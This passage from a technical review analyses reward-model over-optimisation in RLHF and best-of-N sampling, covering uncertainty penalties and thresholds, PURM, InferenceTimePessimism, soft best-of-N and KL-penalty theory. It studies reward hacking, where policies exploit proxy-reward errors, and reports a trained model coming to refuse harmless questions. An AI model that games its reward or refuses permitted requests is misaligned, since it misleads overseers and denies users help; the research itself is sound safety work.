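Xu and colleagues' more basic objection to measuring variance on single responses is that each reward model's scores contain an arbitrary constant. If the third model in the example added 3 to each of its scores, the variance of A would jump from 0.03 to 1.63, and a threshold of 0.5 would reject all four responses. High variance may thus mean only that the models' constants differ. Developers can avoid this by centring each model's scores before comparing them, or by measuring disagreement about the difference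 between two responses. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* used the second method on its ten scoring layers and found that real disagreement remained.

### Where the rules enter best-of-N, PPO and GRPO

In best-of-N, the rule replaces the final ranking, so the developer returns the response with the highest adjusted score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a rule similar to the penalty, returning the response whose reward has the highest lower confidence bound. With a threshold, all N responses may fail, in which case the developer could draw more, return a response sampled from the reference policy without selection, or decline to answer.

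In PPO, the adjusted score replaces the proxy reward before the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. With an uncertainty threshold, PPO can either drop uncertain responses from the batch or give them a low reward. The policy learns nothing from a dropped response, whereas a low reward pushes it away from that response and similar ones. The low reward keeps the policy closer to familiar responses, but it also teaches the policy to avoid good responses that are unfamiliar.

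GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, so changing one reward affects every advantage. If A, B and C form a group, their advantages under the mean scores are −1.40, 0.86 and 0.54, so the update discourages A, the sound response, and favours B, the overrated one. Under the penalised scores, the advantages are 0.58, −1.41 and 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, only A is kept, and the prompt contributes nothing to training because there is no other response to compare A with.

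How a developer removes a response from a group also matters. *Drop the Act* (2026) applies a hard mask in GRPO, though not for reward uncertainty. It trains models to write reasoning that reflects how they reach an answer, and masks any response that a separate classifier rates as too performative. A masked response gets zero reward and zero advantage, but its zero reward still counts towards the group's mean and standard deviation. This makes sense when a program checks the answers and zero means failure, as it does there, but zero has no such meaning in a learned reward model's scores. If the constant in the scores made A's reward −3.6 instead of 1.4, two masked zeros would turn A's advantage from positive to negative. Calculating the mean and standard deviation from only the surviving responses would be safer.

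Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, keep every response but reduce the weight of uncertain ones. Their reward model outputs an interval for each reward, which they calibrate on held-out data (a conformal estimate) and convert into a noise variance nᵢ. They subtract the average noise from the variance of the group's rewards to get a signal variance s², and set the advantage to

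Aᵢ = [s² / (s² + nᵢ)] · (rᵢ − group mean) / s

The factor in square brackets is close to 1 for a confident score and close to 0 for a very uncertain one. Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A useful short answer scores 8, while a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The four scores average 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the useful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66.

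The weighting fixes only part of this. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the long answer and 1 for each of the others. The long answer's advantage drops from 1.66 to about 0.40. But the group mean is still an unweighted 9, so the good answer remains below it. The good answer's advantage falls further, to about −0.22, because s is smaller than the original standard deviation. Weighting the mean as well would help.

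The formula does deal well with GRPO's tendency to inflate tiny differences in reward. If the average noise exceeds the variance of the group's rewards, s is nearly zero and so are all the advantages. However, all this is still a proposal. Pan and colleagues measure how accurately the model predicts rewards on existing datasets, and leave broader tests of RLHF training to future work.

### Setting a hard cut-off

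Lou and colleagues provide the clearest test of an uncertainty threshold in RLHF. They trained a language model with PPO, penalising responses whose uncertainty exceeded a cut-off, then had GPT-4 compare the results with the starting model. They measured uncertainty by summing a single reward model's predicted variances over its attributes. Training without a cut-off gave a win rate of 60.2%. Cut-offs of 10, 30 and 50 all did better, and 50, the loosest, did best. Lou and colleagues think the stricter cut-offs left too few usable responses to learn from. The best cut-off may well be above 50, since they tested none higher.

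A second experiment set the cut-off by rank instead. The language model wrote responses to 8,000 prompts, the reward model ranked the responses to form preferred and rejected pairs, and the language model was trained with DPO on the less uncertain half of the pairs. Training on all the pairs gave much worse results and could leave the language model worse than before training. This reward model had not been built to match the language model, so many of the responses probably differed from its training data. With the filter, it outperformed a reward model that had been built to match.

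*Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) applies a fixed share in another area of reinforcement learning, where an agent trains partly on experience simulated by a learned model of its environment. It ranks the simulated steps by estimated error and keeps only a set fraction with the smallest errors. A fixed share is easier to choose than an absolute cut-off because it doesn't depend on the scale of the estimate, and it always leaves something to train on. But it keeps the same share even when every score in the batch is unreliable, which may happen late in training. An absolute cut-off would reject more responses as the policy moved further from the reward model's training data.

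A developer could also choose the loosest uncertainty cut-off that reaches a target accuracy on held-out comparisons. Lou and colleagues measured accuracy on 2,000 prompts after removing those with a response whose uncertainty was above various cut-offs, and found that less uncertain predictions were more accurate. But held-out comparisons resemble the training data, so the same cut-off may let through more errors once optimisation has changed the responses.

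Xu and colleagues use a threshold but keep every pair. When the uncertainty about a pair exceeds the cut-off, they send it to a judge, DeepSeek-R1, which is a much larger and slower reasoning model. Its judgement of which response is better replaces the predicted difference in reward. This works easily with training methods like GRPO, because an advantage depends only on differences in reward within the group. The choice of cut-off depends on how many pairs it is practical to send to the judge. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, a cut-off of 1.45 sent 1.9% of pairs to the judge and raised accuracy from 87.3% to 88.0%. A cut-off of 1.30 sent 42.5% and raised accuracy to 91.6%, close to the 92.3% that the judge reached alone. In training, they used cut-offs from 1.35 down to 1.20, which sent between 6.6% and 18.3% of pairs.

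A filter can also use the score itself to judge reliability. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, drew ten answers to each of 164 programming problems and found that their reward model was more reliable when it gave high or low scores than when it gave middling ones. They therefore filtered the responses PPO learns from. To choose a filter, they measured how well the proxy reward predicted the share of correct programs among responses with similar scores. With no filter, the reward explained 89% of the variation. Keeping only the best- and worst-scoring responses raised this to 95%, while keeping only the best lowered it to 45%. This method needs true scores for some responses, which are easy to get for code but hard for open-ended answers. Drawing ten answers per problem is also only mild optimisation, so the result provides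 little evidence about the extreme scores that heavy optimisation can reach.

### A predicted distribution in detail: PURM

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* presents a reward model, PURM, that learns a distribution of rewards from ordinary comparisons. For each response the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the reward follows a normal distribution with those values. The difference z between the rewards of two responses is then also normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². PURM keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but averages it over the possible differences:

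P(1 preferred to 2) = E[σ(z)]

where σ(z) is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, not the standard deviation. The loss takes the same form as for an ordinary reward model, and training approximates the average by drawing random values of z.

The network learns the standard deviations without being given target values, because a wide spread pulls the predicted probability towards 50% and so changes the loss. Suppose the mean reward for the preferred response is 2 points higher than for the other response. The predicted probability of the correct label is 88% with no spread, but only 78% if z has a standard deviation of 2. This raises the loss, so training reduces the spread. If the mean for the preferred response is instead 2 points lower, the same spread raises the probability of the correct label from 12% to 22% and cuts the loss from 2.13 to 1.49, so training increases the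 spread. The network therefore learns wide distributions for the kinds of response on which it tends to be wrong.

PURM does not use the standard deviation directly as its reward uncertainty. The argument is that a wide distribution may still be easy to rank if it lies far from all the others. It measures the overlap of two distributions with the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

BC = √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

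Here σ₁ and σ₂ are standard deviations again. The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate. Two distributions with standard deviations of 1 and means 2 points apart have an overlap of 0.61, and at 4 points apart it is 0.14. The uncertainty u of a response is its average overlap with a large number of other responses. During PPO, the algorithm stores the distributions of the responses it has sampled, starts calculating u once it has more than 100, and compares each new response with up to a million of the most recent. The reward becomes

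μ − λu, with λ = 10

and the usual KL penalty applies as well.

With this measure, a response that the reward model confidently overrates could gain an advantage from the penalty, at least until such responses fill the stored list. Suppose the stored responses all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Another response with the same mean and standard deviation has an uncertainty of 1 and a penalised reward of −10. A response with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation has an uncertainty of 0.14 and a penalised reward of about 2.6. The penalty widens the gap between them from 4 points to more than 12. Even if the high-scoring response had twice the standard deviation, its penalised reward would be about 0, still far above −10. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores is a further problem, because the average compares responses to different prompts.

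PURM nevertheless did well in its own tests. The researchers used an 8B reward model to train a 3B language model with PPO, and GPT-4o-mini judged how often its responses beat those of GPT-4o:

| Reward used in training | Highest win rate | Training step at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Five models, mean | 47.0% | 896 |
| Five models, worst score | 50.3% | 896 |
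| Five models, penalty (λ = 0.5) | 47.8% | 896 |
| PURM, λ = 10 | 54.7% | 960 |

The untrained language model won 14.6% of the time. The language model trained with the ordinary reward model came to refuse harmless questions, such as how much alcohol a person can drink per day, while the one trained with PURM answered them. With λ at 0, PURM performed about as well as the ordinary reward model, which suggests that the penalty, rather than a better mean, produced the gain. With λ at 50, the language model failed to learn a stable strategy. Replacing the overlap with the standard deviation lowered the win rate, so the overlap was useful in this experiment despite its odd behaviour with extreme scores.

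The comparison with ensembles is less reliable. The researchers tried several values of λ for PURM but took the ensemble's value from earlier work, where it had been tuned for different reward models. The table gives the best point of each training run but not how much results vary between runs, so PURM's lead of about 4 points over the worst-score rule could shrink if the runs were repeated. PURM also delayed the decline but did not prevent it, so a developer would still need an independent measure of quality to know when to stop training.

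## Theory of best-of-N: why more samples can hurt, and what pessimism guarantees

So far, the evidence for the uncertainty rules has come from examples and experiments. For best-of-N, there are also proofs of how far the true reward can fall as N grows, and of how choosing differently among the same samples can limit the fall. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study both questions for a single prompt, taking the reward model as given. An algorithm may draw responses from the reference policy and look up each one's proxy reward and probability. They measure the computation it uses by the number of responses it draws.

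### Regret, reward error and coverage

The results use three quantities, with all rewards between 0 and a fixed maximum, here 1.

Regret is the expected true reward of a good comparison policy minus that of the algorithm. The comparison policy can be any policy, such as one that always answers correctly.

The reward error ε² is the average squared difference between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's responses:

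ε² = E[(proxy reward − true reward)²]

Because ε² is an average, it can be tiny even if some scores are completely wrong. Suppose one response in 10,000 scores 1 but should score 0, and every other score is exact. Then ε² = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01.

The coverage coefficient C measures how much more often the comparison policy π* gives its typical responses than the reference policy π₀ does:

C = E[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], averaged over responses y drawn from π*

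If 10% of the reference policy's answers are correct, and the comparison policy gives only those answers, in the same relative proportions, then each correct answer is 10 times as likely under the comparison policy as under the reference policy, and C = 10. A high C means the reference policy rarely produces some of the answers that the comparison policy favours, which is poor coverage.

Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret much below √(Cε²), even with unlimited samples. The comparison policy may favour responses that the reward model misjudges, and an algorithm cannot tell from the proxy rewards which responses those are. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this limit is about 0.03, ignoring constant factors.

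### Two terms that pull in opposite directions

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove that, once N is somewhat larger than C, the regret is at most a constant times

C · log(1/ε) / N + √(Nε²)

The term with N in the denominator is the cost of searching too little, since a small batch may contain no good response. The term √(Nε²) is the cost of trusting the reward model too much. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the bound takes these values:

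| N | Cost of too little search | Cost of reward errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 440 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The best N is about 440, where the bound is still ten times the limit of 0.03. At 10,000 samples the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the maximum possible regret.

Reward errors can do more harm as N grows because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Errors on rare responses barely affect ε², the mean squared reward error under the reference policy, but best-of-N can give them up to N times as much weight. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error of the returned response is at most √(Nε²).

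Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the regret of best-of-N matches √(Nε²) up to logarithmic factors, so best-of-N can do nearly as badly as the upper bound allows. For example, suppose that one response in 440 has a true reward 0.2 below all the others and a proxy reward just above theirs. The reward error is about 0.0001, as before. With N = 440, the batch contains at least one such response 63% of the time, and best-of-N then returns one.

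A developer can avoid this by lowering N, but that also makes good responses harder to find. Because N controls both how widely best-of-N searches and how exposed it is to reward-model errors, best-of-N can't reach the optimal rate in general. Even at the best N, its regret shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas the optimal regret shrinks in proportion to ε. Making the reward model ten times as accurate therefore improves best-of-N's guarantee by a factor of only about 4.6.

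Best-of-N does much better under a stricter condition, uniform coverage, which limits the largest value of π*/π₀ instead of its average. If correct answers make up 10% of responses, as in the example above, the largest ratio is also 10. The bound's search term then falls exponentially, as e^(−N/10), and the whole bound at N = 50 drops from 0.99 to about 0.08. However, the largest ratio can be much higher than the average. If the comparison policy gives 0.1% of its probability to a response that the reference policy produces once in a million draws, that response adds only 1 to C but has a ratio of 1,000. Huang and colleagues expect such gaps for most open-ended tasks.

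If no reward model score is off by more than e, the damage is also limited, because the response that best-of-N returns is at most 2e worse than the best one in the batch, whatever N is. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) derive a bound from this worst-case error that also stops growing with N. But nobody can check the largest error over all possible responses, although a developer can measure the average error on a sample.

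### How InferenceTimePessimism works

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that separates the amount of search from the exposure to reward errors. It aims at the policy π that maximises

E[proxy reward] − β · χ²(π ‖ π₀)

where the chi-squared divergence is half the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. Squaring makes the penalty rise steeply when a few responses become many times more likely. The solution has a simple form:

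π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · max{0, (proxy reward − λ(x)) / β}

Here λ(x) is a cut-off, unrelated to the λ in the uncertainty penalty. A response that scores below it gets no weight, and above it the weight rises linearly with the score. The requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 determines the cut-off, so the developer doesn't choose it.

Suppose a batch has five responses with proxy rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The chance of returning each one depends on β:

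| Proxy reward | β = 0.02 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 18% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 30% | 32% | 24% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 70% | 45% | 28% |
| Cut-off λ(x) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.325 | −0.40 |

With β = 0.02 the result is the same as best-of-5, and with β = 1 it is not far from picking at random.

The algorithm has two steps. It first draws N responses and finds the cut-off that makes their average weight equal to 1, which takes little more than sorting the scores. It then draws a new batch and goes through it one response at a time, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight that any response could have. It returns the first response it accepts. With β = 0.1 in the example, it always accepts a response scoring 1.0, accepts one scoring 0.8 about 43% of the time, and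 rejects the others. If it accepts nothing, it returns one more draw from the reference policy. (In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used the same batch for both steps and fell back on best-of-N instead.)

No response can become more than 1/β + 1 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and this cap does not depend on N. The corresponding cap for best-of-N is N itself, so every extra sample gives rare errors more influence. In InferenceTimePessimism, extra samples only make the cut-off more accurate and a rejection of the whole batch less likely. Once N is large enough, somewhat above 1/β, the regret is at most a constant times

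√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β

and stays below that level for every larger N. This puts a floor under the expected true reward. The true reward may still decline as N grows, if a smaller N happened to do better than the bound, but it can't fall below the floor.

The best β is ε/√C, or about 0.003 in the running example. Each of the three terms is then about 0.03 and the total is 0.09, compared with 0.31 for best-of-N at its best N. The lower regret requires about 3,300 samples instead of 440, again ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least about 1/ε samples to reach the optimal rate, so part of this increase is unavoidable.

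A developer knows neither ε nor C, so has to find β by trial. If β is ten times too large or too small, the bound rises to about 0.35, which removes the advantage over a well-tuned best-of-N. The same error in N raises best-of-N's bound further, to 1.1 if N is too small and 0.67 if it is too large. Tuning is also simpler with InferenceTimePessimism, because the developer can set N as high as the computing budget allows and adjust only β.

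Using chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence also affects how many draws rejection sampling needs. Under a KL penalty of strength β, a response can become up to e^(1/β) times as likely. With β = 0.1, that is about 22,000 times, compared with at most 11 under the chi-squared penalty. The number of draws needed is of the same order as these maximum ratios.

### A cut-off on reward

The hard threshold in InferenceTimePessimism's weights, λ(x), applies to the proxy reward rather than to its uncertainty. Two responses with the same score therefore have the same chance of acceptance, even if one score is much more uncertain. The KL penalty has the same limitation. The threshold rejects responses with low scores, but the errors that cause over-optimisation are among the high scores.

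The chi-squared penalty makes the method pessimistic by limiting how far the policy can move from the reference. If the reward model's mean squared error over the reference policy's responses is ε², its average absolute error under another policy π is at most √((1 + 2χ²)ε²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from the reference. Penalising this divergence therefore limits the effect of reward errors without identifying them. The method needs no uncertainty estimates, so it is useful when the available ones are poor. But like the KL penalty, it also restricts the policy where the reward scores are reliable.

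Better information about individual scores should allow a better choice. *From Curiosity to Caution* proves that a correctly designed pessimistic rule does strictly better than best-of-N in an idealised model, where the true reward is a linear function of normally distributed features. The proof requires the uncertainty to have the right form, and we cannot assume that it does for a neural reward model.

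### Where the true reward peaks

The regret bounds describe the worst case. For a particular reward model, the effect of increasing N depends on how the true reward varies with the proxy ranking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) uses the rank u from the derivation of the KL formula, where the winner's rank has density N·u^(N−1). The expected true reward at any N is then the average of the true rewards at each rank, weighted by this density.

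Their illustration uses a true reward proportional to u^12 · (1 − u), scaled to have a maximum of 1. It rises up to the 92nd percentile of the proxy ranking and then drops to zero at the very top. The expected true reward under best-of-N is proportional to N / ((N + 12)(N + 13)), which gives:

| N | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 12 or 13 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 156 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

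The proxy orders more than 90% of the responses correctly, yet by N = 156 the average true reward of the selected response has fallen back to its level at N = 1. As N grows, best-of-N almost always selects a response from the top of the proxy's ranking, so whether the true reward eventually falls depends on how the proxy orders the responses there.

The curve can have two peaks if the true reward rises and falls twice as proxy rank increases. Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, which is too strong, though it holds if the true reward rises and then falls only once, as in their example. Suppose that responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward are good, as are those between the 99.9th and 99.999th, and all others are bad. The chance of returning a good response is then about 61% at N = 3, 5% at N = 50, 94% at N =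 5,000 and 37% at N = 100,000. The riddle about holes and water showed a similar pattern, though only in a single run. A developer who stops increasing N at the first decline may therefore miss a higher peak.

Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune to find the best N. It takes a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and solves for the N at which the slope of the expected true reward is zero. The true scores could come from a stronger model acting as judge, and the developer needs them only once, for calibration. If the expected true reward has multiple peaks, though, its slope is zero at more than one N, so it would be safer to calculate the whole curve.

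### Soft best-of-N

Another way to limit optimisation is to choose less greedily. Soft best-of-N draws N responses and returns one at random, with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the proxy reward and T is a temperature. It approaches ordinary best-of-N as T approaches zero, and a random draw from the reference policy as T becomes very large. With T = 0.1, the five responses in the earlier example would be returned with probabilities of 0.03%, 0.2%, 1.6%, 12% and 86%.

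*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that as N grows, the expected proxy reward of soft best-of-N approaches that of the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. The gap eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but this can take many samples at a low temperature. With T = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee may require about 22,000 samples to bring the gap down to half of the target. The result covers only the proxy reward, so soft best-of-N will also exploit any errors in the proxy that the target policy exploits.

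How much smoothing helps depends on the quality of the reward model. Aminian and colleagues bound the gain in true reward by the sum of two terms, one that grows as the temperature falls and one that reflects reward errors. The error term vanishes when the proxy is perfect, so ordinary best-of-N is then the better choice, but an intermediate temperature can do better when the proxy is imperfect. They tested this with a 1B language model on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, using another language model as judge. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large N, and smoothing reduced the fall.

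HedgeTune can also set the temperature at a fixed N. It looks for the temperature at which, among the responses that soft best-of-N would choose from a batch, the true reward no longer rises with proxy rank. At a higher temperature, soft best-of-N would lose useful information, and at a lower one it would follow the proxy too far. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, after reversing the proxy's ranking for the best few per cent. With the top 5% reversed, tuned soft best-of-N gained about 10% over ordinary best-of-N from around N = 50. They warn that their single-peak result does not cover soft best-of-N, and that the calculation can be numerically unstable.

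The right amount of caution may differ between prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that it depends on how many responses score close to the maximum. If very few do, the steep weights of soft best-of-N work better because the challenge is to find those responses. If many do, a chi-squared penalty is safer because small errors can easily determine which one is chosen. Their method estimates this from the proxy scores for each prompt and moves between the two rules accordingly. In their tests, InferenceTimePessimism avoided the decline but stopped improving early.

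That criticism needs a qualification, because *Best-of-Tails* analyses a simplified rule in its theory. Under this rule, the weight is at best proportional to the proxy reward, with no cut-off that rises as the penalty weakens. A response scoring 1.0 therefore never gets more than twice the weight of one scoring 0.5, however small the penalty, whereas the original algorithm can put all its weight on the top response. Hsu and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimate of crowding is noisy below about 50 samples. Because the estimate uses only the proxy scores, it can't distinguish many good responses from many overrated ones.

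### A kinder verdict when success means winning comparisons

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) questions how Huang and colleagues measure success. Multiplying every proxy reward by 10 greatly changes the squared error but doesn't change which response best-of-N returns. Reward models also learn from comparisons, so the size of a true reward may have no clear meaning. Sriraman and Block therefore measure quality by win rate, the chance that a response beats a random draw from the reference policy, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model's error, p, by how often it misorders two random responses.

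The regret in win rate is then at most a constant times

N · p · log(1/p) + E(N / log(1/p))

where E(M) is the part of the comparison policy's probability that exceeds M times the reference policy's. If correct answers make up 10% of responses and the comparison policy draws evenly from them, E(M) is zero for any M of at least 10. The bound again has one part that falls with N and one that grows. The difference is that Sriraman and Block prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is therefore close to optimal by this measure.

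The results are consistent. In the hard cases for expected reward, a few rare responses have rewards very different from their scores. The win rate ignores the size of the difference, so these cases reduce it only slightly. Too large an N still causes over-optimisation under either measure.

To prevent that, Sriraman and Block propose a simple variant. Draw N responses, keep the top N/M by proxy reward, and return one of those at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 100, for example, it picks from the ten highest-scoring responses. Its regret is at most a constant times

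E(M) + M · p + 1/N

so additional samples can't make the guarantee worse. As with InferenceTimePessimism, a fixed cap limits how much more likely any response can become, and here the cap is about M. But the variant needs only the ranking, with no cut-off to calculate and no rejection step.

In Khalaf's example, choosing at random from the top tenth would give an expected true reward of 0.78 for any large N, which beats the best result of ordinary best-of-N (0.68). Choosing from the top hundredth would give only 0.16, less than a random response. Developers using this variant would therefore still need to tune the fraction, even though a large N is no longer a danger. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain dominant where developers don't need performance to hold up as N grows.

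They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism's regret on win rate, even at the best β, can be arbitrarily many times larger than their variant's at the best M. One weakness is that InferenceTimePessimism's weights depend on the sizes of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, while the variant would return the same responses.

Win rate counts a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one equally, as one loss each, so a policy could win most comparisons and still produce rare disasters. It also leaves little room to register improvement beyond best-of-100, which with a perfect reward model beats a random response about 99% of the time. When the opponent is a different model, such as GPT-4, the bound grows with the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities for any response, which could be enormous for long answers.

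### Assumptions that practice may break

The guarantees in terms of ε assume that the reward model is accurate on the reference policy's own responses to the given prompt. This may fail because developers often use a reward model trained on another model's responses, and a low average error over many prompts can hide large errors on a few. InferenceTimePessimism keeps the policy near the reference, but this does not help if the reward model is unreliable on the reference policy's responses.

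The example's ε of 0.01 is also very optimistic. With a typical error of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and C = 10, even the optimal rate is 0.63, which guarantees almost nothing. The win-rate bounds are similarly weak. If a reward model misorders one pair in ten, the error term for best-of-N passes 1 at N = 5, and the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained disagreed with about three in ten human labels. In practice, best-of-N often helps at much larger N, presumably because real errors are placed less harmfully than in the worst case. The formulas are more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for choosing N.

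The advantage of InferenceTimePessimism over a well-tuned best-of-N depends on the gap between average and uniform coverage. There is no gap when answers are simply right or wrong and the comparison policy draws evenly from the right ones. Huang and colleagues suspect this is why many of the differences in their tests, which all used tasks with right-or-wrong answers, were not statistically significant. They expect a larger advantage when the reward also depends on the quality of the reasoning.

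## Theory of RLHF: KL penalties, uncertainty penalties and shared errors

Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, but RLHF has no such limit. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales. A response with a high enough reward can therefore get most of the probability, however rare it was.

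Suppose that 89% of the reference policy's responses are ordinary, with true and proxy rewards of 0. Another 10% are good, with true and proxy rewards of 1. The last 1% are flawed, with a true reward of −1 but a proxy reward of 1.5. The optimal policy then depends on β:

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
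| 1 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 2.68 | 1.24 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | 4.22 | 1.47 | −0.87 |

A KL penalty of the right strength helps, but that strength cannot be inferred from the proxy rewards. The penalty also cannot separate the good responses from the flawed ones, because any β that makes the good responses more likely makes the flawed ones more likely by an even larger factor.

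*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact formula for the change in true reward. The change equals the covariance, over the reference policy's responses, between the true reward and the factor by which optimisation multiplies each response's probability. True reward therefore rises only if better responses tend to get larger factors. As β falls, nearly all the probability moves to the few highest-scoring responses, so true reward depends almost entirely on their quality. The loss from using a proxy depends on e^(error/β), which is about 72 billion for the flawed responses at β = 0.1.

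These formulas describe the exact optimum, which training may not reach. In tests on summarisation and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N came close to the best possible proxy reward at each KL divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The flawed responses above did limited harm at moderate β because their scores were only slightly too high. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if some errors are enormous. Their result concerns heavy-tailed errors, for which the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

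The proof constructs a policy that exploits the tail. Pick a very high score t. The new policy returns responses scoring above t with probability c/t, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. These responses add at least about c to the average proxy reward, because each scores more than t. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log(1 / P(score > t))

where P is the probability under the reference policy. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t increases.

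For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, with t = 1,000,000 and c = 100. The new policy returns a response scoring above t once in 10,000 attempts. These responses have an average score of 1.5 million, so they raise the average proxy reward by 150, at a KL divergence of 0.003 nats. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.08.

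The policy behaves like the reference 99.99% of the time, so its true reward hardly changes, provided that the true reward is light-tailed. As t and c increase, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence and the gain in true reward both go to zero. The usual formula for the optimal policy also fails, because the average of e^(r/β) is infinite for every β.

Training would not necessarily find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues point out that it is only one of many policies with a high proxy reward, and that both the reward and the KL divergence may grow during training, perhaps along with the true reward. Bounding the reward by clipping the scores would rule the problem out, but it would also hide real differences if some outcomes are far better or worse than others.

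Light-tailed errors are benign if they are also independent of the true reward. If the proxy reward is V + X, where V is the true reward and X the error, then

e^((V + X)/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β)

and the optimal policy raises V exactly as it would with a perfect reward model. The error only makes the same improvement cost more KL divergence. If V and X both follow a normal distribution with variance 1, then at β = 0.5 the true reward rises by 2 points for 4 nats, whereas a perfect reward model would need 2 nats. As β approaches zero, the true reward grows without limit, assuming it has no upper bound.

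Whether the errors are independent of V matters as much as the tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V again has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Responses with V between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses get exact scores. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet responses scoring above 1 have an average true reward of about 0.74, and those scoring above 3 only about 0.34, because most of the top scores belong to mediocre responses with large positive errors. (The paper gives the limit as the score rises as 0, but it is 1. Either way, the true reward stops growing.) Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall.

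The reward models they measured looked light-tailed. The scores that Starling, a 7B reward model, gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. So were a 1.4B model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens, although Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They then searched directly for strings with high scores. Returning the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about ordinary responses, but tens of thousands of samples reveal little about the far rarer events in the construction, and a better search might find higher scores.

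For rewards that do have heavy tails, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence of order α > 1:

(1/(α − 1)) · log E[(π/π₀)^α]

where the average is over the reference policy's responses. It charges much more for making a rare response common. At order 2, which is closely related to the chi-squared penalty, the policy in the example above has a divergence of 23 nats instead of 0.003. They prove that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the expected proxy reward finite for a family of heavy-tailed distributions, those with tails like e^(−x^θ) for θ below 1. A limit on proxy reward prevents the runaway case, but it doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves.

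### Deriving the pessimistic reward

Unlike these penalties, the pessimistic reward of Hahami and colleagues uses information about which scores are doubtful. Their adversary replaces the distribution p of a response's possible rewards with a distribution Q that minimises

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

This is the RLHF objective turned upside down, so the adversary multiplies probabilities by e^(−r/β) where the optimal policy multiplies them by e^(r/β). Substituting this Q into the expression gives the pessimistic reward:

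−β · log E[e^(−r/β)]

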